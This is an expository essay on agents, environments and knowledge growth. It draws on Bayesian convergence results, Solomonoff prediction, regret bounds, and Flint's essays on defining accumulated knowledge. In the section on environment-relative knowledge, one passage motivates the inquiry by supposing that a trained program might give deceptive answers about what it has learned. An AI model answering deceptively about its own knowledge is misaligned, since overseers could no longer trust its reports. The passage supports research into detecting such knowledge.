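# Does an agent's knowledge grow from its own rules alone, or only through an environment it models?

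## Agents, environments and what "knowledge growth" could mean

In artificial intelligence and related fields, an agent is a system with an internal state that receives inputs, updates the state and produces actions. The agent's environment is whatever receives those actions and produces those inputs. A thermostat and its room fit these definitions, as do a chess program and its opponent. Some agents also learn, which at minimum means that their internal states change in response to inputs in a way that looks like gaining knowledge. The update rule, or learning rule, is the function that takes the current state and the latest input and returns the next state.

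A programmer can write an update rule in a line or two without mentioning any particular world, but what the agent ends up knowing seems to depend on the world it meets. Does the growth in its knowledge come from the rule alone, or does it also need an environment? Answers have come from probability theory, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is). Writers in these fields often do not answer one another, and no single published exchange defines the dispute. The discussion below ends by sorting their answers into four views, a grouping made in hindsight.

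### Two machines and a loop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a compact version of the standard formal picture. Start with a set A of possible actions and a set S of possible inputs. Together they make up the interface, which is the only route by which the two sides affect each other. The agent then has three parts:

- a state space X, the set of internal states it can be in;
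- a readout r, a function from X to A, which gives the action for each state;
- an update u, a function from X and S to X, which gives the next state.

The environment has its own state space Y and a single evolution function e. The function takes the environment's current state and the agent's action, and returns a new environment state and an input for the agent.

One time step goes like this. The agent is in state x and the environment in state y. The agent produces the action r(x). The environment takes in that action, moves to a new state y′ and emits an input s. The agent moves to u(x, s). Written as one function on pairs of states, that is

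h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

The function h needs nothing from outside. Coupling the two machines has produced a closed system, and once somebody picks the two starting states, h settles everything that happens afterwards. (This is the deterministic version. Put probabilities in place of the functions and the shape of the picture stays the same.)

Reinforcement learning usually models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which Y is the hidden state, probabilities replace the function e, and a reward at each step measures how well the agent is doing. The agent never sees Y directly, so it must choose its actions based on the history of its inputs or a summary of it, and X holds the summary.

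*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. The environment hides one bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh fair coin flip, and action 1 leaves it alone. Either way the agent then receives a copy of the bit, and the copy is wrong with some fixed probability. The agent has three memory states:

- In α it takes action 0 and moves to β, whatever input arrives.
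- In β it takes action 1, then moves to γ on an input of 1 and back to α on an input of 0.
- In γ it takes action 1 and returns to α.

With an error rate of 10%, the memory state β gives no information about the hidden bit, because the agent ignored its first reading. In γ, the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9. One step later the agent is back in α, which it also reaches after a reading of 0, and the memory state again gives no information about the bit. Any knowledge the agent had of the bit lasted exactly one step.

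The mathematics of agents and environments doesn't identify either one as the knower. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines both as functions from past signals to probabilities of the next signal. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) similarly says that its equations describe an arbitrary pair of coupled systems, with nothing "agentive" in them, and that the claim that a state encodes a belief is an interpretation added to the equations. The clean separation between agent and environment is itself an assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as typical of single-agent reinforcement learning, and Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that real agents are parts of the worlds they act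 in.

### An agent that counts

Most of what follows needs only a simpler learner. Its state is a pair of counts, (heads, tails), which starts at (1, 1). After each toss of a coin, it adds one to the matching count. Its readout is heads/(heads + tails), an estimate of the coin's bias, meaning the probability of heads. After 7 heads and 3 tails, its state is (8, 4) and its estimate is 8/12, or 0.667.

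The coin is the environment, and the agent's estimates do not affect its tosses. It fits the deterministic picture if Y holds the list of all future tosses and e returns the next item.

The estimate after seven heads in ten tosses is 0.667 rather than 0.7 because the counts start at (1, 1), which treats every possible bias as equally likely before the first toss. The resulting formula is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. Under that assumption, each pair of counts corresponds to a spread of probabilities over the possible biases, and adding one to a count does exactly what Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities given evidence, requires. The spread has a standard deviation of 0.29 at the start and 0.13 at (8, 4). After 70 heads and 30 tails, it is about 0.045, with an estimate of 0.696. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl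 and McGregor, 2021) uses a counting machine of this kind as an example and interprets it as inferring the bias of a coin. The spread of probabilities is part of that interpretation, since the machine itself contains only two integers.

### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether the agent's knowledge grows from its own rules alone combines at least three questions, each with a different answer for the counting agent.

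Somebody can state the rule without mentioning the environment, since "add one to the matching count" is complete as it stands. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor similarly define a machine by a space of states, a space of inputs and an update, with no outside world in the definition. A researcher can also study such a machine while feeding it any inputs. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* imagines an experimenter who, like Descartes' malicious demon, supplies an arbitrary series of sensations. The rule does refer to the interface, since a device with two counters has to receive one of two signals. But "heads" and "tails" are only labels on those signals, and the same device would run unchanged on a record of wet and dry days. The designer may well have had coins in mind when choosing (1, 1) as the starting point, but the rule works the same either way.

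The agent's history depends on its inputs as well as its rule. The rule alone guarantees that after ten tosses the two counts add up to 12 and the estimate lies between 1/12 and 11/12. Eleven states fit those limits, and the tosses determine which one the agent reaches and by what path. Seven heads followed by three tails take the estimate up to 0.889 and then down to 0.667, while three tails followed by seven heads take it down to 0.2 before it rises to 0.667. All 120 orders of seven heads and three tails end at (8, 4).

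The rule does not even determine the probability of reaching (8, 4), which depends on the coin. A coin with a bias of 0.7 gives exactly seven heads in ten tosses about 27% of the time, and a fair coin about 12% of the time. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) defines the agent and the environment as separate systems, and the probabilities that actually govern the stream of signals exist only once the two are coupled. In the three-state example, the environment also depends on the agent, whose actions determine when the hidden bit changes. A counting agent could also take its inputs from its own predictions, with no coin involved.

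People disagree about whether a given change of state counts as knowledge. Suppose the coin is fair. Before the first toss the agent's estimate is 0.5, which is right. After the toss it is either 0.667 or 0.333, and both are wrong. If knowledge means accuracy about this coin, the agent has lost some. Yet the agent has followed Bayes' rule, and the first toss does help on average over all the biases the coin might have had, reducing the expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.056. Whether the agent's knowledge has grown therefore depends on whether we judge it on this one coin or across the range of coins the agent might have met.

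Suppose the agent reaches (8, 4) with a coin that favours heads, and we then replace the coin with one that favours tails. Nothing inside the agent has changed, but its estimate, which was close to the truth, is now far off. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor deliberately allow for cases like this. In their framework, an interpretation of a machine depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, so the beliefs it assigns can be consistent and still wrong about the world. The agent's beliefs would also be wrong if the "coin" strictly alternated between heads and tails. After ten tosses the counting agent would be at (6, 6) and estimate 0.5, although anyone who had spotted the pattern could predict the next toss with certainty. Its two counters cannot represent the pattern, so more tosses would not help.

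### Measuring what a state carries

One way to make the third question precise is to ask how much the agent's state reveals about something else. Mutual information is the standard measure. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(original; copy) = H(original) − H(original | copy),

where H is uncertainty in bits and the bar means "once the copy is known". Take a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and copy it with a 10% chance of error. Before anyone looks at the copy, the uncertainty about the original is 1 bit. Afterwards one value has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The copy therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the original. MacKay (2003), in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives the same figure as the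 capacity of a channel that flips 10% of its bits, meaning the highest rate at which anyone can send messages through it with as few errors as they like.

The measure also applies to the counting agent. If the coin's bias is drawn uniformly at random, the agent's state carries about 0.28 bits of information about the bias after one toss and about 1.23 bits after ten. Later tosses add less than early ones because some of their information is already in the counts.

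But this depends on the bit being drawn at random. A copy has mutual information with the original only if the original could have been different. If the original bit is always 0, even a perfect copy carries no information about it. Likewise, an agent facing one particular coin with a fixed bias has zero mutual information with that bias until somebody specifies a range of coins it might have faced and how likely each one was, and the formula doesn't determine who specifies them.

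Mutual information may be the wrong definition of knowledge. In the series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed physical system. In the comments on the first essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Rohin Shah summarizes four candidate definitions and a counterexample to each, and Flint approved the summary.

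Three simple definitions of knowledge growth each have a counterexample. Under the first, a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings, but a map stored in a computer as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline. Under the second, a region gains knowledge as the mutual information between it and its surroundings increases. Light falling on a rock disturbs electrons inside it, so the rock accumulates a great deal of this information, yet few people would say it knows much. Under the third, information counts only if it is held in high-level states, such as a computer's digital states, that someone can predict without tracking the underlying physics. By that standard, a video camera left running would know far more than a person, though the person is much better at building models and acting on them.

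Under the last candidate definition, knowledge accumulates when a thing's actions become more finely tuned to its particular environment. This is hard to square with the case of a ship that sinks after its crew has mapped a coastline but before anyone uses the map, because it seems wrong to say that no knowledge was accumulating on board. A similar problem arises with the counting agent. If the update u stays the same but the readout r is changed so that the agent gives the same output in every state, the counts still go from (1, 1) to (8, 4), yet the agent has learned nothing under this definition.

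Not everyone accepts the counterexamples. One commenter on Flint's essay, duck_master, held that mutual information is basically the right definition for knowledge about the world, and accepted that the rock has knowledge. Flint replied that he wanted something both informative and ready for action, because he would like to be able to look inside a robot vacuum cleaner and find out whether it has built up a sophisticated understanding of human psychology before it acts on that understanding. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, argued that a collection of particles represents knowledge only within some interpretative frame, which is close to the idea that Virgo and his co-authors formalize.

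The four views differ on that third question. One holds that the learning rule is enough, because an agent that revises its estimates correctly is gaining knowledge by the only standard available to it, whatever is sending the inputs. Another holds that knowledge must be about an environment, so the step from (1, 1) to (8, 4) is only a change in two numbers unless they are related in the right way to a coin. A third, which Virgo and colleagues defend in their 2025 paper, holds that the agent's model is an observer's interpretation of the agent, which the agent's dynamics allow but do not uniquely determine. The fourth begins with a single set of rules that produces both agent and environment. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), for example, the agent is an automaton running inside an environment that can carry out any computation, so the agent's learning rule is part of what the environment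 does.

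## The view that the learning rule is enough

A Bayesian agent settles how it will respond to every possible history before the first input arrives. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to all the sequences of inputs it might ever receive, and it changes those probabilities only by conditioning. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes conditioning for sequences of zeros and ones. If the first bit is 1, the agent gives probability zero to every sequence that begins with 0 and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one, keeping their ratios the same. It does the same after each later bit.

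For three tosses, the counting agent's prior assigns 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. If the first two tosses are heads, only two sequences remain possible, with prior probabilities 1/4 and 1/12, so the probability of a third head is 3/4. The counts (3, 1) give the same answer.

If a different prior gives each of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8, the two sequences that remain after two heads are still equally probable, so the probability of a third head is 1/2. An agent that extends this prior to any number of tosses will condition correctly forever and never change its prediction for the next toss. Conditioning alone therefore does not make an agent learn from experience; the prior must also treat past tosses as relevant to future ones.

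### The biological version

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held a related view of living things, which they called structural determinism. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), they argue that the environment can trigger changes in an organism, but the organism's current structure determines those changes and which events can affect it at all. In one experiment they describe, a researcher rotates a tadpole's eye by 180 degrees. When the grown frog sees a fly with that eye, it shoots its tongue in exactly the wrong direction. Maturana and Varela conclude that the movement comes from the wiring between retina and muscle and involves no picture of the fly's real position. They also imagine a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. People on shore congratulate him on avoiding the reefs, but he has only ever dealt with levers, dials and the relations between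 them.

They did not think that an organism lives in a world of its own making, and by knowledge they meant effective action in an environment, so their view only partly supports the Bayesians'. The words "trigger" and "specify" also suggest an unequal relationship between organism and environment that is absent from the formal model. The update function takes both the state and the input, and everything the counting agent learns about the coin comes through the input.

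### Justifying the rule without mentioning a coin

A complete learning rule might still be a bad one, so anyone who thinks the rule is enough needs a reason to follow it that does not depend on the environment the agent will face. One traditional reason is based on betting.

Suppose an agent's prior gives the second toss a 2/3 probability of heads if the first is heads, but the agent plans to use 1/2 instead once it sees the first head. Suppose also that it accepts any bet at odds it considers fair. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it a $1 bet on the second toss landing heads for $2/3, and promises to refund the price if the first toss is tails. If the first toss is heads, the bookmaker buys the bet back for $1/2, so the agent loses $1/6 on it. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for $1/12, a bet that pays $1/6 if the first toss is heads. With both bets, the agent loses $1/12 however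 the tosses land.

David Lewis devised this argument for conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It appeals to supporters of this view because it uses only the agent's own odds and plans. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out an agent whose odds are wildly wrong about the coin, as long as the agent's plans agree with those odds.

The counting agent still seems to assume something about the world, namely a coin with an unknown bias. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist, showed in the 1930s that it need not. Imagine someone who judges that the order of the tosses is irrelevant: any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable, however many tosses there are. Tosses judged in this way are called exchangeable. By de Finetti's representation theorem, there is then exactly one way μ of spreading probability over the numbers p from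 0 to 1 such that, for every sequence with k heads in n tosses,

P(sequence) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

The left-hand side involves only tosses, while the right-hand side is what someone would calculate if they believed the coin had a fixed bias p and held opinions μ about its value. For the counting agent, μ is spread evenly over the possible values of p, and the formula gives each sequence of seven heads and three tails a probability of 1/1,320. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of seven heads in ten tosses is 1/11, the same as for any other number of heads from zero to ten.

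De Finetti denied that a coin has an objective probability. His theorem let him explain why talking about a coin's unknown bias is still useful as shorthand for a pattern in someone's opinions about tosses.

The judgement does have to extend to any number of tosses. If a bag holds one red and one black ball and you draw both without replacement, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no coin of unknown bias behaves this way, because every coin has some chance of landing the same way twice.

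More importantly, de Finetti removed the assumption that the coin has a fixed bias, but exchangeability still requires the agent to assume that the order of the tosses doesn't affect their probability. This is a substantial assumption, and it may be false. A person who holds it can never come to expect strict alternation, the pattern that the counting agent's two counters could not represent.

### Doob's theorem and the agent's confidence in itself

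Joseph Doob's work on martingales gives a reason to expect that a coherent agent's opinions will eventually settle. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a Bayesian agent's probability for any fixed proposition is one. After one head, for instance, the counting agent gives probability 2/3 to heads on the hundredth toss. It expects that figure to rise to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to fall to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. Doob proved that bounded martingales, such as these probabilities, converge with probability one.

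Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, considers what the agent expects to learn about an infinite series of tosses. For any proposition about the series, the agent is certain (it assigns probability one) that, as it learns, its probability for the proposition will approach one if the proposition is true and zero if it is false.

A Bayesian agent has reason to expect to learn whether a proposition is true only if the full series of observations would settle it. Belot gives the example of someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. No number of results will show which kind of coin it is.

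The theorem's "probability one" is also the agent's own probability. Belot imagines an agent that starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads. The agent will reach the truth only if the coin has that bias, but it expects to succeed because it gives every other bias a probability of zero. Clark Glymour and John Earman complained that theorems of this kind only describe how Bayesian agents believe their opinions will behave. In *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* (2020), Michael Nielsen responds by looking for the conditions under which opinions actually settle.

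### Solomonoff's bound on actual errors

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proved a result in 1978 about how well an agent will really predict. Take a list of possible sources, each of which gives a probability for the next bit after any history. Give every source a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than one, and let the agent predict with the weighted mixture, updating by Bayes' rule. If the data really do come from a source on the list with weight w, then over the whole infinite future

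expected total of (agent's probability − true probability)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

The proof begins with the mixture, which contains the true source and so gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the true source gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the true source's probability to the mixture's therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. This logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions at that step.

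Solomonoff's list contains every source that a computer program can specify, and a source whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The bound is then about 0.35 × K, or about 35 for a 100-bit source. For that source, the agent should expect to be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times, however many predictions it makes.

This result is much stronger than Doob's because it concerns the true probabilities rather than the agent's opinion of itself. But it requires the true source to be on the list, an assumption called realizability that is harder to meet when the agent is part of the world it predicts. The agent's rule sets the list and the weights, but whether the list includes the true source also depends on the world.

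No computable predictor has a list that includes every computable source. Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any computable predictor, a second program can calculate each prediction and output the opposite. Suppose the counting agent bets on heads whenever its estimate is at least 1/2. The second program can defeat it by outputting tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. The estimate is below 1/2 just before every head and exactly 1/2 just before every tail, so the agent loses every bet. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable.

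### Regret bounds, with no assumption about the source

Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, does without a true source. The learner has N experts, which may be people, programs or fixed formulas. In each round it picks one to follow at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then finds out how badly every expert did on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each expert's weight by e raised to the power −η × loss, where η controls how fast a bad expert loses influence. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turns out to have been best. With a suitable η, after T rounds,

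expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 37, or less than 0.04 a round. For 100,000 rounds, with η adjusted to match, it is about 372, or less than 0.004 a round.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts. This total is never less than the best expert's weight, so one good expert is enough to keep it up, but it shrinks in any round when the learner's expected loss is large. Together, these facts limit the regret to (ln N)/η + ηT/8. For 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, η = 0.15 roughly minimizes this bound.

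None of this involves assigning probabilities to the data. An opponent who knows the algorithm may choose the data, provided they cannot see the learner's random pick for the current round. The randomness matters because an opponent can exploit predictable bets. On the sequence tails, heads, tails, heads, the counting agent is wrong every time, while an expert who always says "heads" is wrong only half the time.

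Bayesian conditioning has the same kind of guarantee. A forecast's loss here is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so confident mistakes have the largest losses. A mixture of 16 equally weighted experts gives any sequence at least 1/16 of the probability that the best expert gives it. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, more than that expert's. Solomonoff's proof starts from the same inequality, then assumes a true source in order to bound the agent's distance from the truth. The bound relative to the best expert doesn't need that assumption.

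This guarantee is the best argument that the learning rule is enough, because a designer can prove it without knowing where the agent will end up. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, aims at a related standard. The guarantee does require that losses have a limit and that the learner find out how every expert would have done. It also compares the learner with the experts only on the data that actually occurred. When the learner's choices affect what happens next, following a different expert might have produced different data, and the bound does not cover that.

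### Priors that lead away from the truth

The statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 that a broad prior is enough to protect an agent learning about coin tosses, but not in every learning problem. An agent can therefore be led astray even if its prior isn't blatantly dogmatic.

In the results Belot reviews, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the agent's probabilities concentrate around it with probability 1 as data accumulate. For a process with finitely many outcomes, such as a coin or a die, this happens exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the hypothesis, however small. The counting agent's evenly spread prior meets this condition for every possible bias.

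The test is not enough for a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as one that can produce any whole number. Freedman showed that, for any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet makes the agent more and more certain of the second on ordinary data from the first. In 1965 he proved that most priors that cover the whole space of hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most", lead to the truth only for a negligible set of hypotheses. Some priors lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is correct, but they are rare in the same sense.

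Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a more ordinary case in 1986. An agent estimates a fixed quantity from repeated measurements whose errors are distributed symmetrically around zero, but the distribution is otherwise unknown. The agent has a standard prior for the quantity and another that covers all symmetric error distributions. For some true error distributions, the agent's probabilities increasingly concentrate on wrong values as the measurements accumulate.

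Doob's theorem is consistent with all this, because a prior always gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses at which it fails. An agent with a good prior and an agent with a misleading one will therefore be equally certain of success, and neither can tell from its own probabilities which kind of prior it has.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot thinks this certainty counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In one of his examples, an agent sees a sequence bit by bit and has to judge whether it is "eventually constant", meaning all zeros or all ones from some point on. Every finite string is compatible with both answers. He calls a prior open-minded on the question if, after any finite amount of data, some continuation would bring the probability of "eventually constant" to at least a half and another would bring it below a half.

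Anyone who knows such a prior can keep the agent changing its mind forever. They show it zeros until it thinks a constant ending is at least as likely as not, then irregular bits until it thinks the reverse, and then start again. This works even if two players take turns adding blocks of bits to the sequence and only one of them wants the agent to keep changing its mind. That player can always succeed, whatever blocks the other adds. Sequences that defeat the agent are therefore typical in the topological sense, even though the agent gives them all together a probability of zero.

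An agent can't solve the problem by settling the question after finitely many bits, because it will be wrong about some of the continuations. Changing the prior doesn't solve it either. If the sequences on which the prior fails can be listed, the agent can move a little probability onto each of them, but Belot shows that the new prior will fail on infinitely many sequences that the old one handled.

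He grants that non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty, but objects that a Bayesian agent is not allowed to admit it. A Bayesian weather forecaster is likewise certain that its probabilities of snow will match the observed frequencies in the long run, at least when it sorts its forecasts into those above and below a half. But its forecasts will be badly wrong if snow falls on exactly the days when it gives snow a probability below a half, as in Putnam's construction.

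Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), questions whether open-mindedness of this kind is always a virtue. Suppose someone thinks that a coin's bias is a rational number and gives every rational number from 0 to 1 positive probability. Once they have seen one head and one tail, they are certain that the sequence will never become constant. Nothing seems wrong with this conclusion, even though it concerns an infinite future and rests on a handful of tosses. No prior can be open-minded about every set of sequences, so an agent has to choose which sets to be open-minded about. Huttegger also objects that a set's topological size need not determine its probability, and that nobody observes an infinite sequence.

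Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues go further in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018). They argue that the topological conditions behind the objection are self-defeating, because those conditions require extreme opinions in advance about matters such as the long-run frequency of heads.

Adam Elga replies by dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probability that at least one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Doob's theorem depends on this rule. Without it, as Huttegger notes, an agent can even be certain that it will not converge to the truth. Dropping the rule therefore allows the agent to be humble, but it also takes away the agent's general reassurance about convergence.

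Huttegger's 2022 paper keeps the standard theory and extends it with infinitely large numbers. For example, if a fair coin is tossed ν times, where ν is larger than any ordinary whole number, the agent's probability that the last toss lands heads stays at 1/2 through every ordinary finite stage. The agent therefore does not expect to get any closer to the truth with evidence it could collect. In this framework, an agent expects to converge on the truth about a hypothesis exactly when it judges that ordinary, finite evidence is enough. That judgement depends on the agent's priors, so two agents can disagree about it.

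These replies largely answer the charge that Bayesian agents are arrogant. Some let an agent hold more modest opinions about its own prospects, and others deny that modesty requires what Belot thinks it does. But an agent with one of Freedman's misleading priors would be misled however modest it was.

### No free lunch, and what low regret leaves out

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that all learning rules do equally well on cases they have not yet seen, when performance is averaged evenly over every way those cases could turn out. Suppose the counting agent has seen seven heads in ten tosses and bets on heads for the eleventh. Half of all possible continuations begin with heads and half with tails, so an agent that always bets against the majority would be right just as often.

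Averaging evenly over all sequences amounts to using the prior that gave each sequence of three tosses a probability of 1/8. Under that prior, past tosses have no mutual information with future ones, so there is nothing for any rule to learn. A critic can reasonably reply that the actual world isn't like that, and Solomonoff's weights, which favour sources with short programs, are one way to build in that assumption. But this reply relies on a fact about the world. If one learning rule beats another, it does so because it better fits the environments where it is used.

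Regret bounds hold even in Wolpert's evenly averaged world, where there is nothing to learn. If 16 experts guess independently at 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the learner and each expert will make 500 mistakes on average, but the best of the 16 will make only about 472, by luck. The learner's regret is then about 28, within the bound of 37, yet neither the learner nor the best expert can predict the next toss better than chance.

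A learner can also have low regret and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose heads and tails strictly alternate for 1,000 rounds, and there are only two experts, one that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails. Each expert makes 500 mistakes. The regret bound for two experts is about 19, so the learner can make 519 mistakes and still meet its guarantee. Adding an expert that predicts alternation would fix this, but whoever adds it has to suspect that alternation is worth including.

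Even an expert that predicts perfectly may be using a false model. If one expert calculates the positions of the planets from an Earth-centred model and another from a Sun-centred one, and their predictions agree, they incur the same loss in every round. The ratio of their weights therefore never changes, however many observations the learner makes.

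## The view that knowledge needs an environment to be about

On the view that knowledge needs an environment, knowledge is a relation between a system and something outside it, much as being taller than someone is. No description of the system alone can therefore show that its knowledge is growing. Suppose you find a counting agent in a drawer with its counts at (8, 4). By examining it, you can work out that it has received seven signals of one kind and three of the other, but not whether it knows anything about a coin, because the signals might have come from a coin, ten days of weather or a loose wire.

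The hard part is saying how knowledge relates to its environment. Flint's 2021 series of essays is about this problem. He imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wants a way to test the claim using only the physics of the container, without assuming which parts are agents or how they encode anything. The test should also work in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule.

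His reason is practical. Machine learning often produces programs whose inner workings their developers don't understand, and such a program might have learned more about its surroundings or its own training than anyone expected. Asking it questions won't settle what it has learned if its answers might be deceptive.

He tries four definitions of accumulating knowledge and rejects all of them.

### Resemblance and mutual information

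The simplest definition is that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings. A sailing ship whose chart becomes more accurate fits this definition well. To measure the resemblance, you could match each point on the chart with the place it represents and check whether the brightness of one helps predict the brightness of the other.

This test fails for the map stored in a computer. The memory cells aren't laid out like the bays and headlands, so comparing the two at a single moment may reveal nothing.

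Mutual information avoids the problem by comparing many possible versions of the world. For example, a computer in the container might be programmed to find a certain object with a camera and store its location. If the whole system is run many times with the object in different places, the computer's physical state at the end of each run will vary with the object's location, so the computer has gained mutual information with its surroundings. Establishing this doesn't require knowing how the computer encodes the location, or even that it is a computer.

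But the light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's case, so the case, like the rock, gains information. Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor seems to be learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself always equals its total uncertainty, so drawing the diagram doesn't increase that mutual information.

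Some readers defended mutual information. Vikrant Varma compared the computer's case to a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret string of random bits that determines which bits of the message to flip. The encrypted message carries no information about the original unless you have the pad. If unknown background noise scrambles the marks on the case in the same way, the case may carry no information about the object. This argument holds if the noise is as thorough as a one-time pad, but ordinary noise removes only some of the information. Suppose 1,000 spots on the case each record the same bit, with an independent 45% chance of error. One spot carries less than 0.01 bits of information about the recorded bit, but a majority vote among all the spots would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

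In the thread under Flint's opening essay, a commenter called TAG asked how knowledge could ever be absent if mutual information were enough. Another commenter, duck_master, replied that an object always has some knowledge but can lack knowledge of a particular fact.

Another commenter proposed keeping the basic definition and adding to it. Under this proposal, an object knows about anything with which it has mutual information, and it has know-how if it can take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. An object learns if experience makes it better at reaching some goal, and its information is accessible relative to that goal if the information contributes to the improvement. The rock would therefore have plenty of knowledge, but almost none of it would be accessible.

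Flint liked the simplicity of this but pointed out that it now requires a definition of a goal. Another reader had trouble seeing how the method differed from what Flint was already doing, proposing a simple definition, finding where it breaks and refining it. The proposal usefully separates having information from being able to use it, but the ability to use information remains as hard to define as before.

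### Recordings and actions

Flint next tries to exclude the rock with a definition that doesn't mention goals. It relies on what he calls a digital abstraction layer, a way of sorting a system's detailed physical states into groups so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low". You can predict the computer's next step from which cells are high and which are low, without knowing where any electron is. Most groupings don't allow this kind of prediction. For example, if you group the states of the Game of Life by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, you can't predict the next group from the current one.

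On this definition, a region gains knowledge when the states of its digital layer gain mutual information with the detailed state of the whole system. The disturbed electrons in the rock no longer count as knowledge. The computer that maps its own processor does gain knowledge, because its digital memory comes to carry more information about its physical structure.

The video camera left running still does very well by this standard. Worse, if a robot vacuum cleaner replaced its recordings with a model of human psychology derived from them, this could never be a gain in knowledge under the definition, and would be a loss if the model left out any recorded detail. Yet Flint would be only mildly concerned to find the recordings and much more concerned to find the model.

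*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) defines knowledge by its effect on what a system does with its information. Knowledge makes the system's performance more dependent on the state of its environment. Flint gives the example of a computer that has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it combines noisy radio signals into an estimate of the satellite's position, it becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is there and more likely to fail if it is anywhere else.

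You can test for this dependence by "kidnapping" an agent, which means moving it without warning to a second environment after it has spent some time in a first. You then compare its performance with that of an agent that has been in the second environment from the start. If the kidnapped agent does systematically worse across many such moves, it had accumulated knowledge of the environment it left.

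The counting agent passes the test. Suppose it has reached (8, 4) on a coin that favours heads, and you switch it to a coin with a bias of 0.3. Its estimate of 0.667 is now off by 0.367. If it had spent the same ten tosses on the second coin, it would most likely be at (4, 8), and its estimate of 0.333 would be off by only 0.033.

Flint applies the test to go-karts. One uses a camera to plan its turns, so if you replace the right turn it was preparing to take with a left turn, it will handle the left turn badly. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects itself and carries on. The swap makes no difference to this kart, even if you fit it with sensors and a hard drive that records everything. The test therefore correctly attributes more knowledge to the camera-guided kart than to the one that only records.

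Flint gave up on this definition because of the case of a ship that sinks before anyone uses its map of the coastline. Nobody on board was doing anything that depended on the map, so changing the coastline would not have affected how well the ship did at anything. A commenter called Pattern was not very troubled by the case, because someone can acquire information and then die, and the information is lost with them. Flint replied that he wanted to count the knowledge even if the ship was certain to sink, for the same reason that he wants to detect the vacuum cleaner's model of psychology before the vacuum cleaner acts on it.

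A comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out an inconsistency. Flint argues that we could go aboard the ship and see an accurate map, so it would be strange to deny that the map is knowledge just because nobody later used it. But we could also open the go-kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings. If being able to inspect the map is enough, the recordings should count too. The commenter suggested that the difference is how much computation someone would need before they could use either one to steer.

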